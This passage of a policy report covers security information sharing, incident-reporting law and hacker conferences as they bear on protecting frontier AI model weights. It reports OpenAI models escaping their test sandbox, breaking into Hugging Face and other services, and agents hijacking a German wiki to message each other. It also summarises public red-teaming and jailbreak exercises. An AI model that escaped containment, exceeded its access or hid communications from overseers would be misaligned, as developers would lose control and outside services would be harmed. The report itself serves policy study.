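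This protection is due to end on 11 December 2026. Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and has since extended it only for short periods. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the law to run until 2035. They have already lost some legal protection elsewhere. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a new federal council for talks between government and industry lacks the liability protections of its predecessor, which executives had relied on when they discussed incidents in a group.

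### Who contributes and who only listens

Sharing helped most visibly when the same attackers targeted one FS-ISAC member after another. From September 2012, hackers whom American prosecutors later linked to Iran flooded the websites of dozens of banks with traffic. FS-ISAC raised its threat level to "high" in the first days. Banks attacked early could pass on the addresses of the machines involved, and banks attacked later could block those addresses in advance.

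A member also has a reason to read the alerts without sending any. In 2003 the economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed in a theoretical model that sharing can lower every firm's security costs, but firms will free-ride unless something rewards them for contributing. Suppose that warning five competitors costs a company $20 million in lost sales and saves each of them $10 million. The group gains $30 million overall, but the company that gave the warning loses money.

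Few public figures show how many FS-ISAC members contribute, because the traffic is private. There is better evidence about Automated Indicator Sharing, a government exchange that the Department of Homeland Security set up to send threat indicators to companies and agencies automatically. In mid-2018, only six of the roughly 190 outside organisations signed up were sending anything back. The department's inspector general later found that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. A system that depends so heavily on one contributor is fragile, although companies may trust an exchange they own more than one the government runs.

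More members do not necessarily mean better information either. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) studied a group of more than 4,000 volunteers who collected malicious websites during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group mostly repackaged what security companies already knew, but it contributed more new information on its own subject. Existing services had already flagged 58% of the websites on its whole blocklist, but only a quarter of those related to COVID-19. This gives some support for keeping an AI threat-sharing group small and specialised.

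### Google's announcement in 2010

In the past, companies rarely admitted that a foreign government had stolen their secrets. On 12 January 2010, Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced on the company's blog that an attack from China had stolen some of its intellectual property. Google had detected the intrusion in mid-December and found that the attackers had also targeted at least 20 other large companies. It was notifying those companies and working with the American authorities. The security company McAfee named the campaign Aurora.

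The announcement helped people who had never heard of Aurora. The attackers had used a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Microsoft already knew of the flaw from an earlier private report and had planned to fix it in February, but it released an emergency patch nine days after Google's post. Adobe confirmed on the day of the announcement that it had also been attacked. Most of the other victims never identified themselves.

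Operation Aurora is probably the closest precedent for a theft of weights. McAfee reported that the intruders looked for source code, which, like weights, is valuable to a competitor and impossible to take back once stolen. They also used the same flaw against many companies, which supports the case for AI developers warning each other. A warning would be useless if a state built an entirely new operation for each victim, as attackers in RAND's top class can.

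Google's shares fell by less than 1% the day after its post about the theft. The post also announced that Google would stop censoring its Chinese search engine and might leave the country, so investors were reacting to more than the theft. Still, a large company had publicly said that an attack on it came from China, without obvious ruin to its business. In 2011 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, advised listed companies to consider disclosing serious cyber incidents. In 2013 The New York Times described in detail how Chinese hackers had broken into its own network. It is hard to say how much Google's disclosure contributed to either, but the other Aurora victims' silence became harder to defend.

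### What AI developers have agreed to share

Experts on AI security want more exchange of this kind. Gekker and colleagues, mostly from RAND and the security company Irregular, first interviewed senior figures in AI and cybersecurity. They then had 14 people from industry, government and civil society score possible priorities at a workshop, and asked seven others to judge how hard each would be to carry out. Sharing information and incidents ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI companies. It ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for the effort required and how much others are already doing.

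With so few scorers, one participant changing a rating by two points would move the average by a seventh of a point, so the exact rank means little. Irregular sells security assessments, and the paper acknowledges that several of its recommendations could bring the company business. The ones it names concern testing, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships, not information sharing, so there is less reason to suspect that commercial interest affected the rank of information sharing.

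The main existing channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, whose members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may exchange three kinds of information:

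- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including who might be behind an attack and what methods they use;
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biological weapons or hacking.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety or security purposes, such as improving detection, testing models or repairing their own vulnerabilities. A company that learns of a rival's weakness from the exchange is not allowed to use it to win over the rival's customers.

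In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used the agreement to prepare guidance on prompts that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies. It has not published how many reports each member sends, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or most reports come from one or two. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had earlier said that the details of how members used the agreement were unclear.

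A theft of weights would count as a threat under the agreement, but the agreement is voluntary, and the Forum's description of it mentions no duty to tell the other members. The victim would also be hard to keep anonymous. A bank can stay anonymous among thousands of FS-ISAC members, but in a group of six, each recipient has only five candidates, and a detail about the victim's chips or cloud provider could identify the company. However, members who never contribute are easier to notice in a small group.

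The 2015 law also only partly covers the agreement. The methods and internet addresses of someone trying to steal weights are clearly threat indicators. A finding that a new model is good at designing pathogens probably isn't one, so the Forum needs its own legal safeguards against antitrust claims. Sharing customer data is also delicate. The distillation campaigns that American agencies described in September 2026 used accounts at several developers. The developers could find such accounts faster by sharing information, but if every leading developer then refused the same customer, that customer might call it a boycott.

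Some companies that matter for weight security are outside the six-member exchange, including SpaceXAI and Nvidia, whose software many of the members run. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers and is exploring what it could exchange with governments.

### The AI-ISAC that does not exist yet

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader body, an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security, which would share information about AI security threats across critical industries. Banks, power companies and hospitals could then learn about attacks on the AI systems they use. The Forum's six members do not necessarily tell them about these attacks.

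The planned AI information-sharing center had made little progress by February 2026. Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, said that the plan was still "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were still considering how government and industry would share leadership and how to avoid duplicating what companies already had. Who leads the center matters because companies share information more readily with a body that cannot punish them, such as CERT/CC or the banks' own FS-ISAC.

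In July the White House launched a different group, in which AI developers and providers of essential services coordinate on vulnerabilities that AI systems discover. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source models, though officials did not name them. The group helps repair the software that banks and hospitals use, but its stated purpose does not include warning developers about spies trying to steal their weights.

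It is also unclear which agency an AI developer should deal with. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that proposes making AI an official critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency, which would give developers access to a range of federal services. But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) finds that public discussions of President Trump's new task force have left CISA out. On 12 November, the task force discussed national standards for reporting AI safety incidents, but EconoTimes does not report a decision.

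### What the law requires after a theft

California, New York and the European Union all include incident reporting in their rules for frontier developers. Suppose a developer discovers that somebody has copied its best model, but nobody has been harmed yet.

| Rules | Must the developer report the theft? | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | For incidents that qualify, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
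| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | For incidents that qualify, an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that have signed it | Yes, if the breach is serious | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days after the developer becomes aware |

SB 53 counts unauthorised access to model weights, or their removal, as a critical safety incident only if this "results in death or bodily injury", so it does not require developers to report a theft that has hurt nobody. If a thief used a stolen model to help make a weapon two years later, the duty to report would begin only after the weapon had hurt somebody and the developer had learned of the connection. The law does, however, require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft.

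New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 made theft of weights reportable if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. The state later aligned its law with California's. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois now define critical safety incidents identically, and that three of the four kinds require actual harm. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its own developer, so it would not cover theft by a human spy.

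The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary guidance on how to comply with the AI Act. It lists the exfiltration of weights, including by the model itself, as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer's initial report can be incomplete, because the developer then updates the authorities at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, while Meta declined. Under Article 55 of the Act, a developer that has not signed must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). But the Act defines a serious incident by its harms, such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, without mentioning weights, so such a developer could argue that a theft with no visible consequences does not count.

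Rules that protect investors cover some of the gap. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a material cyber incident, meaning one important to a reasonable investor, within four business days, counted only from when the company decides that the incident is material. The theft of a flagship model would presumably qualify. Because the disclosure is public, the thief also learns that the company has noticed, although the attorney general can delay it for reasons of national security or public safety.

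None of these rules requires the victim to warn other developers. A government that receives a report could warn them, but a state emergency office may not know which companies run the same vulnerable product. A sharing group is more likely to reach them quickly.

### Who told whom about the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The incident shows how two AI companies share news of an intrusion when no law or agreement sets out who must tell whom, although it was not a theft of weights by a spy.

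| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9–13 | The intrusion takes place |
| 13–16 | Hugging Face detects the intruder, removes it and reports the break-in to law enforcement |
| 16 | Hugging Face publishes a notice without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation of unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 | OpenAI connects that activity with the Hugging Face intrusion |
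| 21 | OpenAI, having notified Hugging Face, announces its involvement |
| 28 | OpenAI says it is notifying the owners of other services its models had used |

Hugging Face found the intruder with its own monitoring and stopped it before OpenAI, the company responsible, knew that anything had left its network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained how the intruder had entered, described it as an autonomous AI system of unknown origin, and advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI took four more days to recognise the intruder as its own models, and it attributes the discovery to an internal alert, not the public notice. The dates of the intrusion come from Fortune (2026), and those of OpenAI's discovery from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

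OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. One of its teams had seen models reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the May observation was, and testing resumed. A reporting deadline that starts when a company "discovers" an incident would have been hard to apply here, because some employees knew some of the facts weeks before anyone understood what had happened.

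A sharing centre might have shortened the delay. Hugging Face extracted indicators of compromise from a log of more than 17,000 events. If it had sent them to a centre that included every large developer, OpenAI's analysts could have searched their own outgoing traffic for the same addresses. They would have had good reason to look, since the models were moving through OpenAI's network until 19 July. But Hugging Face is not one of the Forum's six participants, and the AI-ISAC did not exist.

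OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was contacting the owners. It had also told Artifactory's maker about the flaw that let the models escape. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

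California's law did not require any of this. At a hearing in August, a state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had thought it unclear whether the incident qualified. The models had arguably deceived their developer, but it was doubtful that the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", as the definition requires. They object that a company often cannot judge such questions before an investigation, which a report is supposed to start.

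OpenAI published far more than a short legal notice would have contained, but it also set limits on what outside researchers could review. Mission Local reports that the researchers it invited, from METR and Redwood Research, could study 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

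The public learned of another episode only from a Reuters report, months after OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI has filed an incident report with the European Commission, but a spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI argues the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. OpenAI is right, and the lack of a standard is a reason to write one.

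### Should a developer have to report?

A developer that loses its weights has more to fear from publicity than Google had in 2010. Its investors have paid for a model that somebody else now has, and its business customers may wonder whether their own data was stolen too. Regulators might impose expensive controls. Disclosure mainly benefits competitors and the public, so companies are likely to share too little.

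Research on share prices suggests that this happens with other cyberattacks. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies had disclosed with those that outsiders had uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% when a hidden one came to light. The researchers explain the difference by arguing that managers disclose mild attacks and hide severe ones, which suggests that voluntary reporting is unreliable for the cases that matter most. Some hidden attacks have presumably never become public.

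The Frontier Model Forum worries that compulsory reporting could damage voluntary sharing, because companies will send fewer messages to fellow members if a message can create a legal duty to report. The Forum also warns that vague definitions would give officials too many trivial reports, and that short deadlines can force companies to guess at causes. Its members have an interest in keeping such rules narrow because they would have to comply with them, but the concerns are reasonable. If developers had to report every suspicious login, officials would soon stop reading the reports.

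These objections are weaker for weight theft, which is rare as far as anyone knows and much easier to define than "loss of control" or "deception". The law could also require a developer to report a theft whether or not it had told its peers, so it would gain nothing legally by keeping the warning from them. Arnold and Llerena recommend making model theft reportable even when it has caused no harm. If a full report would interfere with the response to the theft, they would accept a simple notice first and the details later.

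A company can report an incident to a government without necessarily telling its customers or investors. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and officials must weigh trade secrets and cybersecurity before they pass a report on, according to the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack. The European Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Confidentiality removes much of the commercial harm of reporting, though a listed company may still have to tell its shareholders. It also means the public must rely on officials to act on what they learn.

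Aviation has combined mandatory and voluntary reporting for decades. American airlines must report accidents to federal investigators. Pilots can also report their own mistakes and near misses to a NASA programme that removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The government could similarly require AI developers to report confirmed thefts, while developers continue to share information with each other about failed attempts, suspicious account patterns and new attack methods.

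The government that receives the report also has to be able to use it. Only a national government has intelligence agencies that might trace a stolen copy, so a report that stays in a state emergency office achieves little. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal models. A federal duty to report would be better, provided Congress named an agency to receive reports around the clock and warn other developers without identifying the victim.

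A reporting duty could also discourage developers from looking for thefts, since a company that keeps few logs will rarely discover anything it must report. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger with risk assessments and would set minimum requirements for them. For weights, these would require developers to record who accesses the files and how much data leaves the servers. A company could still quietly decide that an ambiguous log is not evidence of theft. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which matters here because an employee who disagrees with that decision may be the only person outside the thief's organisation who knows there is something to report.

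## Hacker conferences

A duty to report thefts achieves little unless developers employ people who can detect them. The security profession found some of its best people in a subculture that companies and prosecutors once saw mainly as a threat. The two sides often met at hacker conferences, where speakers show how they broke into a product, sometimes with its makers in the audience.

The annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, began in 1984 and is the oldest of the three best-known conferences. DEF CON started in Las Vegas in 1993, when Jeff Moss gathered about 100 friends for what an article archived by News Sniffer calls a hastily assembled party. In 1997 Moss added Black Hat, a more expensive and businesslike event that now takes place just before DEF CON. S&P Global's *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences* (2026) reports that Black Hat drew more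 than 23,000 people in August 2026 and that DEF CON has grown to about the same size.

### From handles to job titles

A conference demonstration can prompt companies to fix a weakness that published papers have not persuaded them to fix. MD5 is a function that condenses a file into a short fingerprint. Cryptographers had known since 2004 that it was weak, but some certificate authorities still relied on it. At the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2008, Alex Sotirov and several colleagues showed that they had used the weakness to forge a certificate authority, which could have been used to issue trusted certificates for fake copies of almost any website. VeriSign, which owned the service they had exploited, stopped using MD5 for the affected certificates within hours.

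A talk also gave the speaker a reputation that did not depend on an employer. In the early years, speakers built that reputation under a handle, or pseudonym. Many hackers later switched to their real names, partly because they wanted jobs. Melanie Ensign, who worked on security at Uber and had long attended DEF CON, said "you can't fill out a W-9 with your hacker handle" (a W-9 is an American tax form).

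In *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), Goerzen and Coleman argue that hackers made themselves employable during the 1990s by publishing vulnerabilities openly and changing their public image. They changed their image through stunts, work with journalists, and the distinction between white, grey and black hats, which expressed how willing a hacker was to break the law. An abridged version, *From subversives to CEOs*, describes how this worked with Microsoft. At Black Hat in 1997, a hacker called Hobbit went through flaws in Microsoft's products, and the company's director of Windows NT architecture interrupted from the audience to dispute a point about encryption. Before DEF CON opened, Microsoft employees had dinner with Hobbit and two other critics, Yobie Benjamin and Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge. Benjamin called the dinner a "good first effort", while Mudge said he had been about to walk out after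 seven minutes. Microsoft later hired some of its critics, including Window Snyder, who started a conference that brought hackers to the company.

Some of this history comes from records made at the time, such as mailing-list posts and a trade journalist's report of the dinner, but some, including the claim that Microsoft had stonewalled its critics, comes from what people told Goerzen and Coleman long afterwards. It is also hard to say how much the hackers changed Microsoft. Bill Gates made security the company's highest priority in 2002, after years of ridicule at conferences, but also only months after Code Red and other worms had infected its customers' machines. The careers of individual people who found work through conferences are well documented, but the number who did so is known only from recollection.

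In a 2000 article for the computing association USENIX, the security specialist Marcus Ranum complained that former black-hat hackers had mostly gone legitimate for the money and still did much the same things. This concern matters more for weights than for most software, because an insider with the right access may not need to hack anything to steal them.

### The L0pht in the Senate

On 19 May 1998, seven members of the L0pht, a Boston-area hacker group, testified before a Senate committee under their handles. The chairman, Fred Thompson, asked whether they could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. One member, Mudge, replied that any one of them could do it with a few packets of data, by cutting the large network operators off from each other. The transcript, the U.S. Senate's *S. Hrg. 105-609*, also shows Mudge complaining that many vendors fixed flaws only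 after the group published them.

The L0pht did not demonstrate the 30-minute attack, and CBS News' *Hackers* reported at the time that internet security experts thought such claims might be hyperbole. But the claim was not absurd, because a year earlier a small provider's faulty router had disrupted much of the internet for hours.

Some details of the hearing have changed in the retelling. Congress had already held narrower hearings on cybersecurity (National Security Archive, 2019), though people often call this one the first. Decipher's oral history *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025) says that eight members of the L0pht addressed the senators, but the transcript lists seven.

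Mudge hoped the hearing would start "an ongoing dialogue between the government and hacker groups". Some of the witnesses later influenced policy. Mudge ran a research programme at DARPA, and Chris Wysopal, who had testified as Weld Pond, co-wrote the 2002 draft rules on disclosing vulnerabilities. The hearing itself had less effect. The L0pht had urged the government to hold companies liable when their products failed, and two decades later the National Security Archive judged that many of the basic questions the witnesses raised still lacked meaningful answers.

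Thompson also asked how much damage such a group could do if a foreign government hired it. "We would be in trouble", said a member called Space Rogue. A foreign government had already hired hackers. In 1986 Cliff Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, investigated a 75-cent accounting error and traced it to West German hackers working for Soviet intelligence. *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas* (Whittaker, 2026) describes Stoll retelling the story in Las Vegas forty years later. A state that wants model weights can recruit from the same community as the companies that guard them.

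Government officials and hackers now mix routinely. Fortune (2024) mentions "dunk-a-Fed" pool parties at DEF CON, where officials get soaked. Some evidence suggests that these contacts matter. In a 2026 talk, the former federal prosecutor Leonard Bailey described a long effort inside the Justice Department to change how it applied the hacking laws, and gave much of the credit to researchers who had sought out prosecutors. His account is one participant's memory, but the department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith researchers is documented.

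### Testing chatbots in public

In August 2023 the AI Village, a volunteer group that runs part of DEF CON, tried to bring the same crowd to language models by organising a public red-teaming exercise with two non-profits. Red-teaming in computer security means attacking an organisation's systems on its behalf, as an enemy would, but in AI it usually means prompting a model to see what goes wrong. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* names eight developers whose models people could attack, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, the organisers Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury said they wanted more people to know how to evaluate language models. The White House, the EU and two American science agencies sent observers.

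The *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models over two and a half days and submitted 2,702 examples of bad behaviour from them. ITPro Today reports that it was rather hard to trick the models into breaking their own rules but easy to get them to state falsehoods. CyberScoop described wide gaps in the models' safety systems. Both descriptions could be fair, because a collection of bad answers shows that a model can fail but not how often.

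The organisers changed the design in 2024. The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to catch harmful requests and answers. Participants now had to show that the system fell short of a claim in its documentation, whereas a single bad answer had been enough before. The institute's staff sat in the room and judged each report as a software vendor would.

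| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 | 495 |
| Target | Models from eight developers | OLMo and its filter |
| Task | Get a model to produce a false or harmful answer | Show that the system does not behave as documented |
| Entries | 2,702 submissions | 200 reports |
| Outcome | A public report the following year | Changes to the documentation during the event |

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes the judging. The judges asked whether a flaw was important, whether the data supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not report only the failures. Most participants were used to software, where one working attack proves a vulnerability, and the judges sent many of their reports back. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for a striking single prompt and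 $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then submitted many jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges first rejected single prompts, benefited from the $50 payments, and was frustrated again when jailbreaks no longer qualified. But the engineer kept talking to the judges, learned to build a statistical case, and left with $2,350.

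Automated jailbreaking would probably miss two of the findings. A participant with a background in policy research noticed that the documentation seemed to endorse OLMo for legal advice and showed that OLMo invented some of its advice. The institute then ruled out that use. While processing reports, the judges found that WildGuard was running with a more permissive setting than they expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer.

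McGregor and colleagues put the total payout at $7,400. *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, from DEF CON Franklin, gives $7,850, shared among 48 people. Either sum is modest for two days' work by nearly 500 people, but the institute also had to supply experts to judge 200 reports, each resembling a small scientific paper.

### The complaint about documentation

The Almanack, which DEF CON and the University of Chicago released in February 2025 to explain hackers' findings to policymakers, has a chapter on public red-teaming exercises titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". In it, Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village, argued that the public cannot properly red-team a model when its documentation barely explains what the model is for. Developers describe their models in model cards, but Cattell considers most of them incomplete and reliant on inadequate tests. A tester who finds odd behaviour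 cannot show that it is a flaw without a clear statement of what the model should and should not do.

Cattell wanted developers to state a model's permitted uses and restrictions, publish the tests that support them, and then invite outsiders to find gaps in both. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* compares the proposed flaw-tracking system to CVE. Cattell wanted the system to make each break "expensive and short lived" but did not expect it to produce unbreakable models.

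The 2024 exercise supports the argument, but its organisers had deliberately filled OLMo's documentation with claims that no model could meet, which gave participants plenty to disprove. A company that faced this kind of testing all year would have a reason to promise less. McGregor and colleagues describe one alternative, in which developers list the uses they support and treat all others as unsupported. They think the best solution is probably to combine such a list with bans on particular uses that turn out to be unsafe. The list would help customers, but it conflicts with how developers sell general-purpose models.

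The Almanack suspects that AI companies prefer to discuss the safety of whole systems because this lets them keep their training methods secret. But the companies have a good answer in the WildGuard episode, where the same model was safer or less safe depending on how somebody had connected the filter. This is why McGregor and colleagues, who include Cattell, want documentation to describe the complete system. A developer could add that outsiders can test some things without a complete model card. OpenAI's biology bounty, for instance, sets five questions and a clear standard for success. But this works because the bounty covers one narrow danger, and Cattell's complaint is about products that claim to do almost anything.

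The next exercise, AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, offered several models built for different tasks, each with a model card stating its intended use and restrictions. The organisers in effect adopted Cattell's proposal, though such a card is much easier to write for a specialised model than for a general one.

### What the 2025 and 2026 conferences added

Recent conferences have revealed more about the software around AI models than the public exercises did. At Black Hat in 2025, Wiz explained a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that Nvidia had fixed in July. SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025) reports Wiz's estimate that the flaw had exposed 37% of cloud environments. Nvidia researchers described how the coding assistant Cursor could run commands on a user's machine without the user's approval. In both cases the researchers had told the companies months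 earlier, so the talks informed other people about the problems but did not prompt the repairs.

DEF CON also hosted DARPA's contest for automated systems that find and fix software flaws. In the 2024 semi-final, the systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15. A team from Georgia Tech also found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program built into many other products, and SQLite's developers fixed it in less than a week. In the 2025 final, the systems repaired nearly three times as many planted flaws as in the semi-final. Developers of frontier models use a great deal of open-source software, so they benefit from repairs like the one to SQLite without taking part in the contest.

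The second Almanack appeared in February 2026. According to the University of Chicago (2026), it describes global standards for AI red-teaming as largely performative and calls for trusted non-governmental bodies to write better ones.

In August 2026, weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, two of the company's technical leaders gave the year's most unusual talk. Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton told an audience in Las Vegas how the models had begun laying the groundwork in May, escaped their sandbox and exploited one vulnerability after another. Whittaker thought it was probably the first account to explain the steps in understandable terms. Defenders at other companies could compare those steps with their own test environments, and no law required OpenAI to share them. But OpenAI chose what to disclose, as it did when it limited what outside researchers could review.

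### Finding people to protect weights

Conferences have helped weight security mainly by bringing together the few people who work on it. Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, when the team had two part-time members. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish recalled a gathering of about 100 people at DEF CON and a reading group that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, ran to train security engineers. By then Anthropic's team had grown to a few dozen. Ladish did not say how many of them came from the gathering or the reading group, and Anthropic was hiring quickly anyway.

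The gathering was probably the forerunner of the AI Security Forum, a one-day event held in Las Vegas just before DEF CON. Its organisers expected about 180 people in 2024 (AI Security Forum, 2024) and about 200 in 2025, when they listed weight security first among the themes (AI Security Forum, 2025). Clinton spoke about how Anthropic had reached ASL-3, an Anthropic engineer ran a simulated crisis, and Jacob Lagerros showed how much an attacker could learn about a giant data centre from satellite images, amateur drone footage and utility diagrams. A Washington version in 2025 drew about 150 people, including staff from the leading developers and several government departments, and held a workshop on securing weights.

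Unlike DEF CON, these forums require people to apply and have a policy on what attendees may repeat. DEF CON has long sold badges for cash without asking for names, so a speaker has to assume that foreign intelligence officers are listening. A developer can safely explain general principles there, but not which of its controls are weak.

DEF CON attendees also have little to practise on. They can buy a router or a voting machine and take it apart, but hardly anyone outside a few companies has worked on a cluster that stores a frontier model. Attendees can learn many of the skills elsewhere, for example by attacking cloud software or running a large open-weight model on rented chips, but they cannot practise getting past the particular mix of approvals, isolated machines and bandwidth limits that a developer uses.

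Developers could provide a realistic target without risking their weights. The US Space Force has sponsored a contest at DEF CON in which hackers attacked a real satellite in orbit, so even owners of very sensitive equipment can lend hackers something to attack. An AI company could build a copy of its storage system, fill it with two terabytes of random numbers, and pay anybody who got them out. If outgoing data were limited to one megabyte a second, a team that broke in at the start of a four-day conference and stayed undetected would get only about 350 gigabytes, or a sixth of the file. The company would therefore have to adapt the rules to the length of the event, for example by making the file smaller or awarding points for each control that a team defeated.

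Such a contest would test the design and help the company find people worth hiring. It would not reveal a forgotten backup or an employee with too much access in the real system. If the design withstood the contest, that would not prove the system could stop a state, since a state would be very unlikely to reveal its best methods in public for a cash prize.

### Are practitioners sharing less?

All of this depends on people being willing to explain what they know. Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's team for simulating attacks, expects them to become more reluctant. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, he argues that publishing an attack used to give defenders some time, because less experienced attackers had to build a lab, make mistakes and learn before they could use the technique. AI developers now train models on the same blog posts, code and recorded talks,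 and the models can guide a beginner through the attack. Fussell therefore predicts that the best work will move to invitation-only chat groups. He cites speakers who leave out their code and toolmakers who vet their users as early signs.

It gives no figures, and the number of talks does not suggest a retreat so far. Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026) counted 2,295 talks over two years at DEF CON, Black Hat and a smaller neighbouring event. Its figures for one year add up to 1,123, which would leave 1,172 for the other. However, a speaker can give a talk and still withhold the most useful part, which a conference programme would not show. Caution about publishing code also predates language models. David Litchfield had doubts about doing so after the Slammer worm.

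In at least one documented case, an AI developer has behaved as Fussell describes. Anthropic withheld details of weaknesses in its internal monitoring, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. That makes sense for a description of one company's defences, which a model could not easily work out for itself. The case for secrecy is weaker for flaws in common software, which models increasingly find without a write-up. Keeping the write-up private may then delay defenders more than attackers.

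Fussell admits that newcomers would find it harder to learn the trade if experts stopped publishing. This would also be a problem for developers that want to protect their weights, because they need many more defenders than the few hundred people who attend the AI Security Forum. Somebody who has never published or spoken at a conference also has little to show when applying to join an invitation-only group.

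## Closed working groups and written security standards

Network engineers have run invitation-only security groups for more than two decades. When attackers flood a website with traffic, the data crosses many internet providers' networks, and the target can often do little until those providers block it. The providers' engineers need to share information within minutes, including which machines are involved and where their own networks are weak. They can't do that at an open conference because the attacker may be there.

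### Admission by vouching

In September 2002, *NSP Security List* (Greene 2002) invited North American network operators to join NSP-SEC, a private mailing list for this work. Under the list's published rules, applicants had to work for a network provider or a similar organisation, and be able to act on what they read, for example by logging into a router to stop an attack. Two existing members had to vouch for them, at least one from a different organisation. The moderators then sent the applicant's details to the whole list, and members had 48 hours to object. If somebody later complained about a member, the moderators removed anything that identified the complainant and gave the member 72 hours to reply. They also re-vetted some members from time to time, since people change jobs.

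Vouching works partly because members risk their own reputations when they recommend somebody. *Risky Business* (Mathew and Cheshire, 2017) examines three common network security problems, including email spam, and argues that defences against them depend on trust between professionals as well as on technology. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, observes that this trust develops slowly, first between people and only later between teams. Trust also weakens as a group grows. The manual for Trident, software for running such groups, cites two practitioners who thought trust begins to fall noticeably at about 100 members, and recommends setting up a new, smaller group for each sensitive investigation.

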